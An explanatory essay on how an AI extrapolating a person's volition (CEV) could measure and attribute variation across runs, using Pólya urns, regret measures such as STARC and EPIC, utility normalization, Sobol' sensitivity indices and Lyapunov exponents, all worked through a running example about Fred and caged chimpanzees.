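An AI can measure how much the order of learning matters by sampling orders at random. Some critics of CEV think that varying the order would be hopeless, because people can learn things in countless orders and form different associations along the way, so the results would be too scattered to use. Twenty arguments can come in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, but a random sample of 1,000 would estimate the share of orders after which Fred objects to cages to within about three percentage points, however many orders there are.

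How much the results scatter depends on how Fred learns. Suppose he follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. He starts with even odds that the cages are wrong, and three arguments multiply the odds by 4, ½ and 3. He ends at 6 to 1 whatever order he hears the arguments in, so the results don't scatter.

Now suppose that each argument Fred accepts makes him more likely to accept the next one on the same side. Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, works this way. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn of white and black balls and puts it back with another of the same color. The share of white balls eventually settles. In the critics' case, the urn starts with one ball of each color, and the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the urn starts with a hundred balls of each color, about 95% of runs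 settle between 43% and 57% white.

So the objection is strong on questions where Fred starts with almost no views, and much weaker where his views are firm. The hunter-gatherer Fred's opinion on an AI's code resembles the urn with two balls. His opposition to turning the solar system into paperclips is more like an urn with hundreds of white balls and one black ball. A thousand simulated Freds might differ in their professions, friends and favorite books and still all reject the paperclips. An AI should therefore measure the scatter separately for each question instead of asking whether the Freds are alike overall.

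The result also depends on which lesson orders the AI allows. A random order may teach Fred calculus before arithmetic, and his confusion would add variation that no sensible education would produce. If ten lessons form five pairs, and one lesson in each pair must come before the other, only 113,400 of the 3,628,800 possible orders remain.

### What forecasters vary

Weather forecasters can't measure the atmosphere perfectly, so they run the same model many times from slightly different starting states and look at how far the forecasts diverge. The equivalent for Fred is making small changes to the scan of his brain. Climate scientists also vary uncertain numbers inside a model, such as those that govern clouds, which corresponds to changing the settings of the procedure. They also compare models from different institutes, which corresponds to giving the whole task to separate teams. One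 team might simulate Fred's neurons while another predicts his choices from his beliefs and desires.

The last kind of comparison matters because a model can be sensitive to its own structure as well as to its starting state. People often call sensitivity to the starting state the butterfly effect, and some philosophers of science call sensitivity to the structure the hawkmoth effect. Yudkowsky mentioned both possibilities, though he named only the butterfly effect. The Freds in different Everett branches, and runs of the program with different random seeds, start almost identically and drift apart. He also suggested that different starting procedures might fall into different attractors, which is sensitivity to structure and could happen even with a perfect scan of everyone's brain.

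A small example illustrates why varying the starting state isn't enough. Suppose a team gives Fred's view of the cages a score, which is positive if he objects to them and negative if he approves. Only the sign matters. Fred starts at about 1, and because he seeks out people who agree with him, the team's model increases the score by 10% a year:

*y* → 1.1*y*

A starting score of 1 grows to about 117 after fifty years. Starting scores between 0.95 and 1.05 all end between 111 and 124, so Fred objects in every run.

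But suppose the real Fred also feels a slight pull toward his neighborhood's habits, which lowers the score by 0.11 a year:

*y* → 1.1*y* − 0.11

The same starting scores now end between about −17 and −5, so Fred approves in every run. The team could add thousands of starting scores to its first ensemble without noticing the mistake. It needs a second model with a different structure, preferably built by people who don't share its assumptions. If both models omit the pull, their results will agree but be wrong.

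Yudkowsky suggested something like a comparison of models, in which CEV might survey the possible starting procedures and the end states they lead to, and extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of them, to see whether one option obviously stood out.

Extrapolating volition differs from weather forecasting in two ways. Forecasters can check their ensembles by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of the days to which they gave a 30% chance. A team could check predictions about what Fred will think next week, but nobody can compare fifty simulated years of his reflection with the real thing. Also, the numbers a weather model uses for clouds describe something in the world, so better measurements should narrow them down, but a team can't settle by measurement whether Fred ought to reflect for ten years or fifty.

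### Which procedures count as reasonable

Too narrow a set of procedures hides variation in a person's extrapolated volition, and too wide a set adds spurious variation. Suppose Fred approves of the cages after any reflection shorter than ten years and objects after any longer one. A team that tries one, two and five years finds that he always approves, and a team that tries twenty, thirty and fifty finds that he always objects. A third team includes Yudkowsky's potted plant among its procedures and reports a disagreement that has nothing to do with Fred. The share of procedures that agree can also mislead. If a team writes nine minor variants of one procedure and one version of another, a 90% majority may reflect only the number of variants.

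Some philosophers doubt that there is a principled way to choose among idealizations. Sobel quotes Arthur Ripstein's argument that, with so many possible idealizations, we can choose among them only by judging their results against an independent standard. He also discusses David Enoch's comparison with a watch, which we have reason to clean because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. We would lose that reason if the reading determined the time. Similarly, if a person's good is whatever an idealized version of them would want, it is hard to say why one idealization is better than another, or why anyone should idealize at all.

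Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of an option isn't really a desire for that option. This gives a reason to inform Fred that doesn't depend on what he ends up wanting. The reply is convincing for facts, and it suggests that a team should include a factual setting if it helps Fred see his options accurately. But it doesn't help much with character. Fred may hate Steve and still see him accurately, so a team can't use accuracy alone to decide how much of the hatred to remove.

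Yudkowsky had a different test, which covers character too. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of getting the future of Islam wrong. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew with the same task. He would refuse to implement the Qur'an, so they need advice that he could accept and that they could follow themselves, such as extrapolating a wiser self and including the whole world. Under this test, a setting is reasonable if people with opposed values would recommend it to each other. That excludes any procedure with one side's conclusions built in, but both ten and fifty years of reflection could pass.

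Excluding procedures because their answers are shocking would be a mistake. Yudkowsky pointed out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A team in 1800 that dropped every procedure whose answers accepted interracial marriage would have found very little variation on the subject. Testing procedures on easy cases is safer. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in box B. A procedure that is given this information and still gives him box A is broken, whatever its answers to harder questions, such as those about chimpanzees.

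Letting Fred choose the procedures doesn't avoid the problem, because he has opinions about more than how to think. Suppose he believes in long solitary reflection, but it would leave him indifferent to his children. He cares about them now, and it isn't obvious why his opinion about reflection should override that.

No rule settles every borderline case, so a team could define a small core set of procedures and a wider set before seeing any results, and report the variation in both. If Fred objects to the cages under every procedure in the core set but only half of those in the wider set, people will know that the disputed procedures make the difference and can argue about those.

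### Searching for agreement

When the runs disagree, Yudkowsky allowed a team to do some searching for a procedure that makes them agree, under five conditions. The team may look only for coherence, not for any other feature of the answer. It must try few procedures, and it must stop at a satisfactory one instead of looking for the best. No procedure may force coherence where none exists. Finally, a person he called the Last Judge must check that the answer makes sense.

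In Yudkowsky's example, the AI can vary how far it extrapolates and try two orders of evaluation. These are orders in which the procedure takes up its own questions, such as whether Fred wants a certain desire to count and what kind of AI he wants, not orders in which Fred learns things. If nothing worked, the AI was to give up, because Yudkowsky considered it a serious error to force a confident answer out of an inadequate procedure.

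Even this search can include twenty procedures, if it combines ten distances with two orders of evaluation. That is more than the sixteen solutions Yudkowsky was so reluctant to flip through, and it gives anyone free to choose among the results up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of influence. Stopping at the first agreement removes the free choice, but it gives influence to whoever decides where the search begins. Suppose that after ten years of reflection people agree to keep the cages, and after fifty they agree to abolish them. A search that starts with short periods stops at ten years and never finds the other answer. To measure the variation, the AI has to run all twenty procedures, even if the first one produces agreement.

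Yudkowsky would allow programmers three tries (1.6 bits) in a different situation, where the procedure works as designed but the programmers or the Last Judge look at the result and refuse to go ahead. His ideas for a second attempt include extrapolating from an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism, or from an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He would call it gerrymandering to search through acceptable solutions for one that suited oneself especially well.

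Retrying is more dangerous than searching for coherence, because people who have seen the results can keep rejecting them until they get the future they prefer. Yudkowsky thought the programmers might have to accept this danger if the alternative was to let humanity perish. But he took a failed first try to mean that they had asked too little of themselves and should rethink their whole strategy before trying again.

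### Simulations that must not be conscious

All these runs need simulated people, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be conscious. An ensemble of a thousand detailed runs with eight billion people in each would simulate eight trillion people, who might experience whatever wars and bereavements the team had chosen to vary.

Yudkowsky answered that one can imagine people and roughly predict them without bringing anyone into existence. But he worried that a ban on conscious simulations could introduce systematic biases, prevent the extrapolation from starting, or block it on particular moral questions.

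A systematic bias could arise if nobody can model grief well without creating someone who feels it. Every simulated Fred would then recover too quickly from the death of a friend, and might take the risk of death too lightly. The AI could look for errors like this by making its models gradually more detailed, up to the permitted limit, and checking whether the answers drift. It could also compare its predictions with what real people do over a week or a year. If the answers keep moving in one direction as the detail increases, they would probably continue to move past the limit, though nobody could say how far. Stable answers would be reassuring unless consciousness itself makes the difference, in which case the answers would change only past the limit.

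Yudkowsky's example of a moral question the ban might block was which simulations count as sentient. People's extrapolated views would be the natural guide to where the limit should be, but the AI has to set the limit before it can extrapolate those views.

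## Choosing how to compare outcomes

After running Fred's extrapolation many times, an AI has to decide how much the answers differ. Suppose that in one run Fred wants every caged chimpanzee released at once, and in another he wants them moved to large reserves. The runs match if the AI asks only whether he objects to cages, but differ if it asks what he wants done with the chimpanzees. Someone therefore has to define what counts as an outcome before the AI can measure the spread.

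| Outcome | Example | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on one proposal | Fred objects to cages | Flip rate: how often the answer changes |
| Ranking of options | Release, then reserves, then cages | Rank correlation: how far the orders match |
| Utility function, a score for every option | Release 10, reserves 9, cages 0 | Regret: the loss, on one run's scores, from doing what another run favors |
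| Share of a population | 80% of people object to cages | Gap in percentage points |

### Paperclips and pizza toppings

In Arbital's example, an extrapolation might find that nearly everyone wants not to be turned into paperclips, while people's views on the best pizza toppings vary widely. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not act on pizza toppings. If a procedure found no agreement even about the paperclips, then according to the entry, someone probably picked a silly way to interpret what people want.

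The same runs can look unanimous or widely scattered, depending on how much detail the AI compares. Suppose two runs both reject the paperclips and have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of thirty other independent features of the future. They will agree on all thirty only about 4% of the time.

Yudkowsky thought most fine details of individual minds might "predictably just add to spread", and he hoped to predict only abstract properties of the result. He thought it impossible, for example, to predict that someone will walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now.

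Too little detail is also misleading. If the AI records only that Fred wants "what is best for the chimpanzees", the results of every run will match, even if in one run Fred thinks cages are best because they keep out leopards.

A sensible rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if the AI would do the same thing in response to both. For example, variation in people's preferred pizza toppings affects what the AI does if it has to stock a remote colony with one topping for a year, but not if people order their own pizza. Under this rule, whoever lists the AI's possible actions also sets the level of detail at which outcomes are compared. They should write the list before seeing the runs, because afterward they could create or remove agreement by making the descriptions vaguer or more specific.

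### Flips and rankings

The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from a reference answer, such as the most common one. If seven of ten runs object to cages and three approve, the flip rate is 30%. This measure is easy to understand and needs no scores, but it ignores how strongly Fred holds his view. If he objects whenever his opposition exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a flip, but a change from 0.51 to 0.99 doesn't.

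Rank correlation uses more of Fred's answer. One version, Kendall's tau, takes every pair of options and checks whether two runs put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It gives every pair of outcomes the same weight, which can produce absurd results. Suppose one run of the extrapolation ranks ten futures for Fred. Nine differ only in the most popular pizza topping, and in the tenth, which is ranked last, the solar system has been turned into paperclips. If another run moves the paperclip future to first place and changes nothing else, nine of the 45 pairs reverse and τ is 0.6. If a run leaves the paperclip future last but reverses the order of the top five toppings, ten pairs reverse and τ is about 0.56, so the change in toppings is larger by this measure.

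Rank correlation also requires a ranking, and someone with circular preferences doesn't have one.

### A divided population or an uncertain estimate

For a whole population, the outcome might be the share of people who agree with a proposal. In Yudkowsky's hypothetical example, this share is between 78% and 82% with 99% confidence, so the estimate is precise even though the population is divided.

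Now suppose that an AI instead gives an 80% chance that everyone would agree and a 20% chance that nobody would. In both cases a person chosen at random has about an 80% chance of agreeing, so the variance of that person's answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance has two parts, however:

total variance = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

Here *p* is the share of people who agree, which the AI doesn't know exactly. In Yudkowsky's case, if the errors follow a bell curve, *p* has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points and a variance of about 0.00006, so nearly all of the total variance of 0.16 comes from disagreement between people. In the other case, people don't disagree at all, and the whole 0.16 comes from the AI's uncertainty about *p*. That AI would be wrong to report 80% support, because it knows that support is either 0% or 100%.

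The 99% confidence covers only the error in approximating one procedure. A procedure with longer reflection might give an equally confident estimate of 30% to 34%. Both ranges are four points wide, but their centers are 48 points apart, so the AI has to compare shares between procedures as well as within each one.

Two runs can also show the same level of agreement even though different people agree in each. If 80% agree in each run, as many as 40% of the population could have switched sides. This matters little if the AI only needs a total, but a lot if it has to check whether it is following anyone's settled wishes.

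### Acting on one run and judging by another

Suppose Fred scores release at 10, reserves at 9 and cages at 0 in the first run, and in the second he prefers reserves to release and release to cages. If the AI follows the second run and creates reserves, it loses one point out of ten on the first run's scores, so the regret is 10%. If Fred had scored reserves at 1 in the first run, the regret would be 90%. The rankings are the same in both cases, so rank correlation doesn't distinguish them.

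*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines regret in this way for reward functions, the numerical scores that some AI systems learn to maximize. It divides the loss by the gap between the best and worst results on the judging function. It takes the worst case over every pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), including pairs that contain neither function's favorite. In Fred's case, suppose a third run ranks release first, cages second and reserves last. The first Fred loses nothing if the AI chooses release. But if release turns out to be impossible, the AI would choose cages, and he would lose nine points out of ten.

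Comparing the scores directly doesn't work. Multiplying 10, 9 and 0 by a hundred changes the scores a lot but leaves the preferences the same. Scores of 0.01, 0.009 and 0 are very close to −0.01, −0.009 and 0, but represent the opposite preferences. An earlier measure called EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), avoids both mistakes, but Skalse and colleagues showed that it doesn't limit regret in their broader sense.

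Their own measures remove from each function whatever doesn't affect the ordering of policies, rescale both functions to a standard size, and measure the distance between them. They proved that a small distance guarantees a low worst-case regret, and vice versa. For this reason, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) treats one of these measures as the "right" way to compare reward functions.

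In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random decision problems, the correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for one of the new measures. Changing how EPIC rescaled the functions and measured distance reduced its correlation to 0.052, so a seemingly minor technical choice can make a measure nearly useless. These problems had only 32 states and four actions, so they were far simpler than any future Fred might want.

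A second experiment used a simulated task of reaching a target, and the researchers estimated the distances from samples. Two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance was zero, came out about 0.9 apart, and a function and its exact opposite came out 1.7 apart. The researchers think this probably happened because their method made all the noise positive. The distances were still in the right order, but an AI that measured the distances between Fred's runs this way could find spread where there was none. It would first need to compare runs it knew to be equivalent, to learn how large a distance noise alone produces.

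### Why regret is closest to the decision

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they ask whether uncertainty about a treatment should worry a doctor. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, argued that the usual measures look only at how likely the decision is to change. The resulting gain is often small, so these measures can greatly exaggerate how sensitive a decision is. They preferred the expected value of perfect information, which is the average gain from learning the truth before choosing:

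average over runs of the best option's score − best average score of any one option

Suppose sixty of a hundred runs prefer onions to mushrooms on a pizza by one point, and forty prefer mushrooms by one point. If the AI serves onions, the flip rate is 40% and the average loss is 0.4 points. Now suppose ninety-five runs prefer reserves to release for chimpanzees by ten points, and five prefer release by a hundred points. Reserves are the better choice on average, with a flip rate of 5% and an average loss of 5 points. The uncertainty therefore looks more serious for the pizza if we compare flip rates, but for the chimpanzees if we compare average losses.

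The main argument for regret is that it reflects both how often an AI would be wrong and how much that would matter, and an AI that has to act needs to know both. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2017), in *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*, make the same point about medical decisions, where there is little value in agonizing over a choice if a mistake would hardly matter. They also report that the expected value of information has no upper limit, which makes it hard to say whether a given figure is large.

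The phrase "perfect information" can mislead when applied to extrapolated volition. If runs differ only in a setting such as the length of reflection, there may be no right run to discover. The formula still gives the average loss when the choice is evaluated against each run in turn.

### Scores without a common scale

The calculation for the chimpanzees assumed that a point meant the same thing in all hundred runs, but nothing in the runs guarantees this, since rescaling a run's scores leaves its preferences unchanged. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice and Bob. Given only their utility functions, it is meaningless to say that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. The same problem arises between two runs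 of Fred, and a run that happens to use larger numbers will dominate the average.

One solution is to measure outcomes in a common unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, count people's utilities as comparable when they share a unit of measurement, which generalizes the economist's practice of pricing everything in terms of one good. Similarly, health economists set a monetary value on a unit of health and convert every treatment's effects into money. Fred's unit might be a year of healthy life. But fifty years of reflection could change how much he values a year of life, and then the unit would differ between runs.

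The alternative is to rescale each run's scores by a statistical rule. MacAskill and colleagues favor giving everyone's scores the same variance, because they think this best gives each person an equal say. That is attractive for Alice and Bob but less so for runs of Fred, because a Fred who has almost stopped caring about chimpanzees would count as much as a Fred who cares about little else.

Dividing by the gap between the best and worst scores, as Skalse and colleagues do, has a different weakness, which is that regret depends on which options are included. If the only options are pizza toppings with scores from 0 to 1, giving Fred his least favorite instead of his favorite gives a regret of 100%. Adding the paperclips at −1,000 reduces this to 0.1%, but it also reduces the regret for the worst choice about the chimpanzees from 100% to about 1%, if their options run from 0 to 10.

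*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes another rule, which sets the scale using the maximum and the mean instead of the maximum and the minimum. With ninety-nine toppings spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus the paperclips, a one-point loss is about 9.5% of the scale under this rule, roughly a hundred times as much as before. So readers need the list of options and the scaling rule to interpret a regret figure.

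Yudkowsky pointed out that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", so every score for Fred is an approximation. Regret is still the best of these measures for an AI that has to act, because it reflects the size of a mistake. But the AI should also report the flip rate, which doesn't depend on the scale of Fred's scores.

### Two ensembles with the same standard deviation

Any of these measures can produce a long list of numbers, and people will want to summarize it with a single number. Suppose the AI scores Fred's support for releasing the chimpanzees on a scale from 0 to 1 in each of ten runs. In a split ensemble, five runs score 0.3 and five score 0.7. In an ensemble with outliers, eight runs score 0.5, one scores 0.05 and one scores 0.95. Both ensembles have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.20 to two decimals.

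The split ensemble suggests two attractors, and its mean describes none of the Freds. The AI should look for whatever sends Fred one way or the other. In the ensemble with outliers, Fred is nearly always undecided, and the AI should examine the two unusual runs, which might be errors or might come from a rare event that changes his mind completely.

The easiest way to tell the two ensembles apart is to plot every run as a dot on a line. The split ensemble forms two clusters, and the other forms one cluster with two outliers. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance, also distinguishes them. It is 1 for the split ensemble, which is the lowest possible value, 3 for a bell curve, and 5 for the ensemble with outliers. For larger ensembles, another option is the dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the nearest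 distribution with a single peak.

The choice of summary also affects decisions. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) studied measures of how well a plan performs across many possible futures, using cases such as Adelaide's water supply and the regulation of Lake Como. Different measures can rank the same plans differently, partly because some use average performance and others the worst case. Likewise, an AI could choose a different option for Fred if it compared his options by average regret rather than by the worst run.

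A plot cannot show an outcome that never occurred in the ensemble. If each run has a 10% chance of being an outlier, ten runs will contain no outliers about 35% of the time. All ten would then score 0.5, and the standard deviation would be zero.

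## Running the variations and finding what drives the differences

When an AI runs Fred's extrapolation many times and the answers differ, it has to find out what causes the differences, because the remedy depends on the cause. If Fred's answer changes with the order in which he hears the arguments, people can discuss which order is fair. If it changes with tiny errors in the scan of his brain, they would do better to improve the scanner or stop trying to predict that answer.

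*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two tasks that researchers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how much a model's results vary, and sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to that variation. A team that reported only that Fred's support for releasing the chimpanzees ranges from 0.35 to 0.85 would have done an uncertainty analysis but not a sensitivity analysis.

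### Eight versions of Fred's answer

Suppose that range comes from three settings, each with two values that the AI codes as −1 and +1. Setting *a* is the order of the arguments, with −1 if Fred hears the case for cages first and +1 if he hears the case against them first. Setting *b* is the length of his reflection, with −1 for one year and +1 for fifty. Setting *c* is his company, with −1 if he reflects alone and +1 if he reflects together with other people. His support for release, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

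support = 0.6 + 0.1*a* + 0.05*b* + 0.1*ac*

The last term is an interaction, meaning the effect of one setting depends on the value of another. Perhaps Fred weighs all the arguments evenly when alone, but in company he and his friends adopt the first view they hear and keep repeating it to each other. The AI would see only the eight results, not the formula.

| Case he hears first (*a*) | Reflection (*b*) | Company (*c*) | Support for release |
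|---|---|---|---|
| For cages (−1) | One year (−1) | Alone (−1) | 0.55 |
| For cages (−1) | One year (−1) | Together (+1) | 0.35 |
| For cages (−1) | Fifty years (+1) | Alone (−1) | 0.65 |
| For cages (−1) | Fifty years (+1) | Together (+1) | 0.45 |
| Against cages (+1) | One year (−1) | Alone (−1) | 0.55 |
| Against cages (+1) | One year (−1) | Together (+1) | 0.75 |
| Against cages (+1) | Fifty years (+1) | Alone (−1) | 0.65 |
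| Against cages (+1) | Fifty years (+1) | Together (+1) | 0.85 |

Six of the eight results are above 0.5, so Fred usually favors release. In both exceptions he hears the case for cages first and reflects in company. The mean is 0.6. Four results are 0.05 away from it, two are 0.15 away and two are 0.25 away, so

variance = (4 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.15² + 2 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.0225

### Dividing the variance among the settings

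The usual tools for dividing a variance are the Sobol' indices, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Two of them are in common use. The first-order index measures what a setting contributes on its own:

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

Here *Y* is the result, *X*ᵢ is the setting, and E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] is the average result when that setting stays at one value and the others vary. Fred's average support is 0.5 when he hears the case for cages first and 0.7 when he hears the case against them first. Those two averages have a variance of 0.01, so the order of arguments has a first-order index of 0.01 / 0.0225, or 44%. For the length of reflection, the averages are 0.55 and 0.65, with a variance of 0.0025, which gives 11%. For company, both averages are 0.6, which gives 0%.

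The total index also includes every interaction that involves the setting:

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

*X*₋ᵢ means all the settings except *X*ᵢ. The AI holds those fixed, measures the variance of the result as *X*ᵢ changes, and then averages that variance over all the values of the other settings. When Fred reflects alone, changing the order of arguments does nothing, so the variance is 0. When he reflects in company, changing the order moves him from 0.35 to 0.75 or from 0.45 to 0.85, and either pair has a variance of 0.04. The average is 0.02, so the total index for order is 0.02 / 0.0225, or 89%. Switching between reflecting alone and in company always moves him by 0.2, for a variance of 0.01, so the total index for company is 44%.

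| Setting | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arguments | 44% | 89% |
| Length of reflection | 11% | 11% |
| Company | 0% | 44% |

The first-order indices add up to about 56%, and the interaction between order and company accounts for the other 44%. The total indices add up to 144% because they count this interaction twice, once for each setting. These figures also follow from the formula. Its three terms vary independently, so the total variance is 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0225.

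*sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021) explains what each index is for. The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if researchers could fix a setting, so it helps them decide which setting to fix first. If people agreed on a fair order for the arguments, the variance of Fred's answer would fall by 44%, from 0.0225 to 0.0125. The total index helps researchers find settings they can ignore, because a setting with a total index of zero never makes a difference.

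Mixing up the two could lead to a serious error. Company has a first-order index of zero, so a team might decide it doesn't matter and have Fred reflect alone in every run, which is simpler to simulate. All his answers would then lie between 0.55 and 0.65, and the team would report that he reliably favors release. With company in every run, his answers would have ranged from 0.35 to 0.85.

The interaction also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Saltelli and colleagues recommend methods that can treat a group of settings as one, and an AI could use this to compare the programmers' choices (here, order and length) with Fred's surroundings (here, his company). The programmers' choices alone account for 56% of the variance, and his surroundings alone account for none. The remaining 44% comes from the interaction between the two, so there's no correct way to split it between the programmers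 and Fred's friends.

### Changing one setting at a time

Changing the settings one by one from a single starting combination can miss a setting that matters. Suppose the AI starts with *a* = *b* = *c* = −1, where Fred's support is 0.55. Changing the length of reflection raises it to 0.65, changing the company he keeps lowers it to 0.35, and changing the order of arguments leaves it at 0.55. The AI would conclude that order has no effect, although order is involved in 89% of the variance.

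The AI made this mistake because it changed the order only while Fred was alone. By the formula, changing *a* from −1 to +1 changes Fred's support by 0.2 + 0.2*c*, which is 0 when he is alone and 0.4 when he is in company. Had the AI started from *a* = *b* = *c* = +1, changing the order would have lowered his support from 0.85 to 0.45, the largest effect of any setting. The method also missed the two highest results, 0.75 and 0.85, because Fred reaches them only when two settings change together.

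This problem gets worse as the number of settings increases. With three settings of two values each, changing one at a time covers four of the eight combinations. With ten, it covers 11 of 1,024. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against the method for settings that vary continuously. If the possible values form a cube and the researcher starts at its center, changing one setting at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube. In three dimensions the ball fills about half of the cube. In ten it fills about a quarter of one percent, so nearly all of the possible combinations remain unexplored.

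Changing one setting at a time works if the settings don't interact and each has a steady effect. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from nineteen fields and could confirm that the model was this simple in fewer than a tenth of them, yet about a third changed one input at a time. They give two reasons for this. When only one thing changes, everyone knows what caused the result. A proper analysis may also produce such a wide range of results that nobody can use the model, and researchers may prefer not to find that out. A team that has spent years building an AI to act on people's extrapolated volition would be tempted in the same way.

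### Sampling when there are many settings

The AI could run every combination for three settings, but ten settings with three values each have 59,049 combinations, so it would have to sample. The usual design for estimating the indices starts with two random lists, A and B, each containing *N* complete sets of settings. For each setting, the AI makes a copy of list A in which only that setting takes its values from list B. Every run in list A has a partner in the copy that differs from it in at most that one setting. Half the average squared difference between partners' results, divided by the total variance, is an estimate of that setting's total index.

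This gives the right answer for Fred. When he is alone, replacing the order of arguments changes nothing. When he is in company, reversing the order changes his support by 0.4, but only half of the replacements reverse it, because the other half draw the same order again. The average squared difference is therefore ½ × ½ × 0.4² = 0.04. Half of that is 0.02, and dividing by 0.0225 gives 89% again.

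According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), this design needs *N*(*p* + 2) runs to estimate both indices for *p* settings. With ten settings and an *N* of 1,000, that is 12,000 runs, which could take too much computation if each run simulates millions of people for fifty years. Researchers often reduce the computation by fitting a faster substitute model that predicts the result from the settings, an approach that *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) develops further. This might work well if Fred's views change gradually with the settings, but it would work less well if they change abruptly, because a smooth model fitted to runs on either side of the change would predict a compromise that no simulated Fred holds.

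### How the team's choices affect the indices

Sensitivity indices depend on which values the team tries and how often it tries each one. Suppose the programmers take Yudkowsky's phrase "grown up farther together" to mean that Fred should reflect in company in 90% of runs instead of half. The variance rises from 0.0225 to 0.0385, the total index for order rises to 94%, and the total index for company falls from 44% to 9%. The index for company falls because company now varies less between runs, though it affects Fred as much as before.

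Saltelli and colleagues mention an extension of sensitivity analysis for politically charged questions, in which the analyst must check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainty of the inputs. For extrapolated volition, this would mean asking people outside the team whether the range of input values was too narrow.

The indices also depend on which outcome the AI measures, which so far has been Fred's degree of support. Suppose instead that the AI will act only on whether his support is above 0.5, and records 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Six results become 1 and two become 0, for a variance of 0.1875. Both indices for length of reflection are now zero, because changing the length never moves Fred's support across 0.5. Order and company each have a first-order index of 33% and a total index of 67%. Company, which had no effect on its own when the AI measured the degree of support,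 now matters as much as order does.

The indices for the yes-or-no answer are more useful to an AI deciding whether to release the chimpanzees. They also avoid a weakness that Puy and colleagues acknowledge, that variance can be a poor summary of uncertainty when the results are very lopsided or have several peaks. An AI deciding how strongly to act still needs the degree of support, so it should calculate both sets of indices, which requires no extra runs.

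Excluding unreasonable combinations causes another problem, because the standard way of dividing up the variance assumes that the settings vary independently. If the team rules out fifty years of solitary reflection as cruel, for example, every Fred who reflects for fifty years does so in company, so part of the effect the AI attributes to length may be due to company. The team could instead analyze one-year and fifty-year reflection separately, then compare the two.

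### Settings and chance

The eight results so far came from one run each, as if nothing depended on chance. Suppose the AI now repeats each combination many times with different random seeds. Fred's support varies around the value in the table, with a variance of 0.0025 for every combination. As with the divided population, the total variance has two parts, here the variance between combinations and the average variance within them:

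0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.025

Settings account for 90% of the total variation and chance for 10%. The AI can separate the two only because it ran each combination more than once. With single runs, it could not have told chance from the effects of the settings, and some of the chance variation would have looked like an additional interaction.

Chance can matter in some settings even when it accounts for a small share of the variance. A variance of 0.0025 is a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve, a Fred who reflects alone for one year, with an average support of 0.55, will fall below 0.5 in about 16% of runs. A Fred with an average of 0.85 will practically never do so. If people agree that one year alone is the right setting, the 90% of the variance that comes from settings no longer matters to them, but about one run in six will still fall below 0.5 by chance.

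Chance also makes weak effects hard to detect. An AI could check whether the 11% for length of reflection is real by randomly shuffling which runs are labeled long and which short. Shuffling breaks any link between length and the results, so any index that length still has is noise. If a thousand shuffles rarely produce an index as high as 11%, the effect is probably real.

Some settings should have no effect, such as the order in which the program lists Fred's neighbors in its memory, but it would be sensible to vary a few of them too. Saltelli and colleagues note that a strong dependence on something supposedly irrelevant can reveal an error in a model, and that researchers who vary everything at once nearly always find errors.

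### Two runs that start almost alike

Sensitivity indices measure how much the settings matter, but not whether tiny disturbances grow. To test that, the AI can run pairs of Freds with the same settings and random seed but very slightly different brain scans, and compare their views after each round of reflection, which might be a year. Suppose the gap in their support for release starts at 0.01 and doubles every round. After six rounds it is 0.64, so one Fred could be strongly in favor of release and the other strongly against it.

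Physicists call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. In its strong form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains, the gap grows exponentially from almost every starting point:

gap after *t* rounds ≈ starting gap × e^(λ*t*)

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average exponential rate at which the gap between two runs grows. If the gap doubles every round, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. If λ is negative, the runs converge. A gap that halves every round shrinks from 0.01 to less than 0.0002 after six rounds, so the AI can ignore small errors in the scan.

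When the gap grows exponentially, a better scanner doesn't help much. If the gap doubles each round, a scan ten times more accurate reduces the starting gap to 0.001 but delays the divergence by only about three rounds. The AI could still predict what share of Freds would favor release, but not what any one of them would think.

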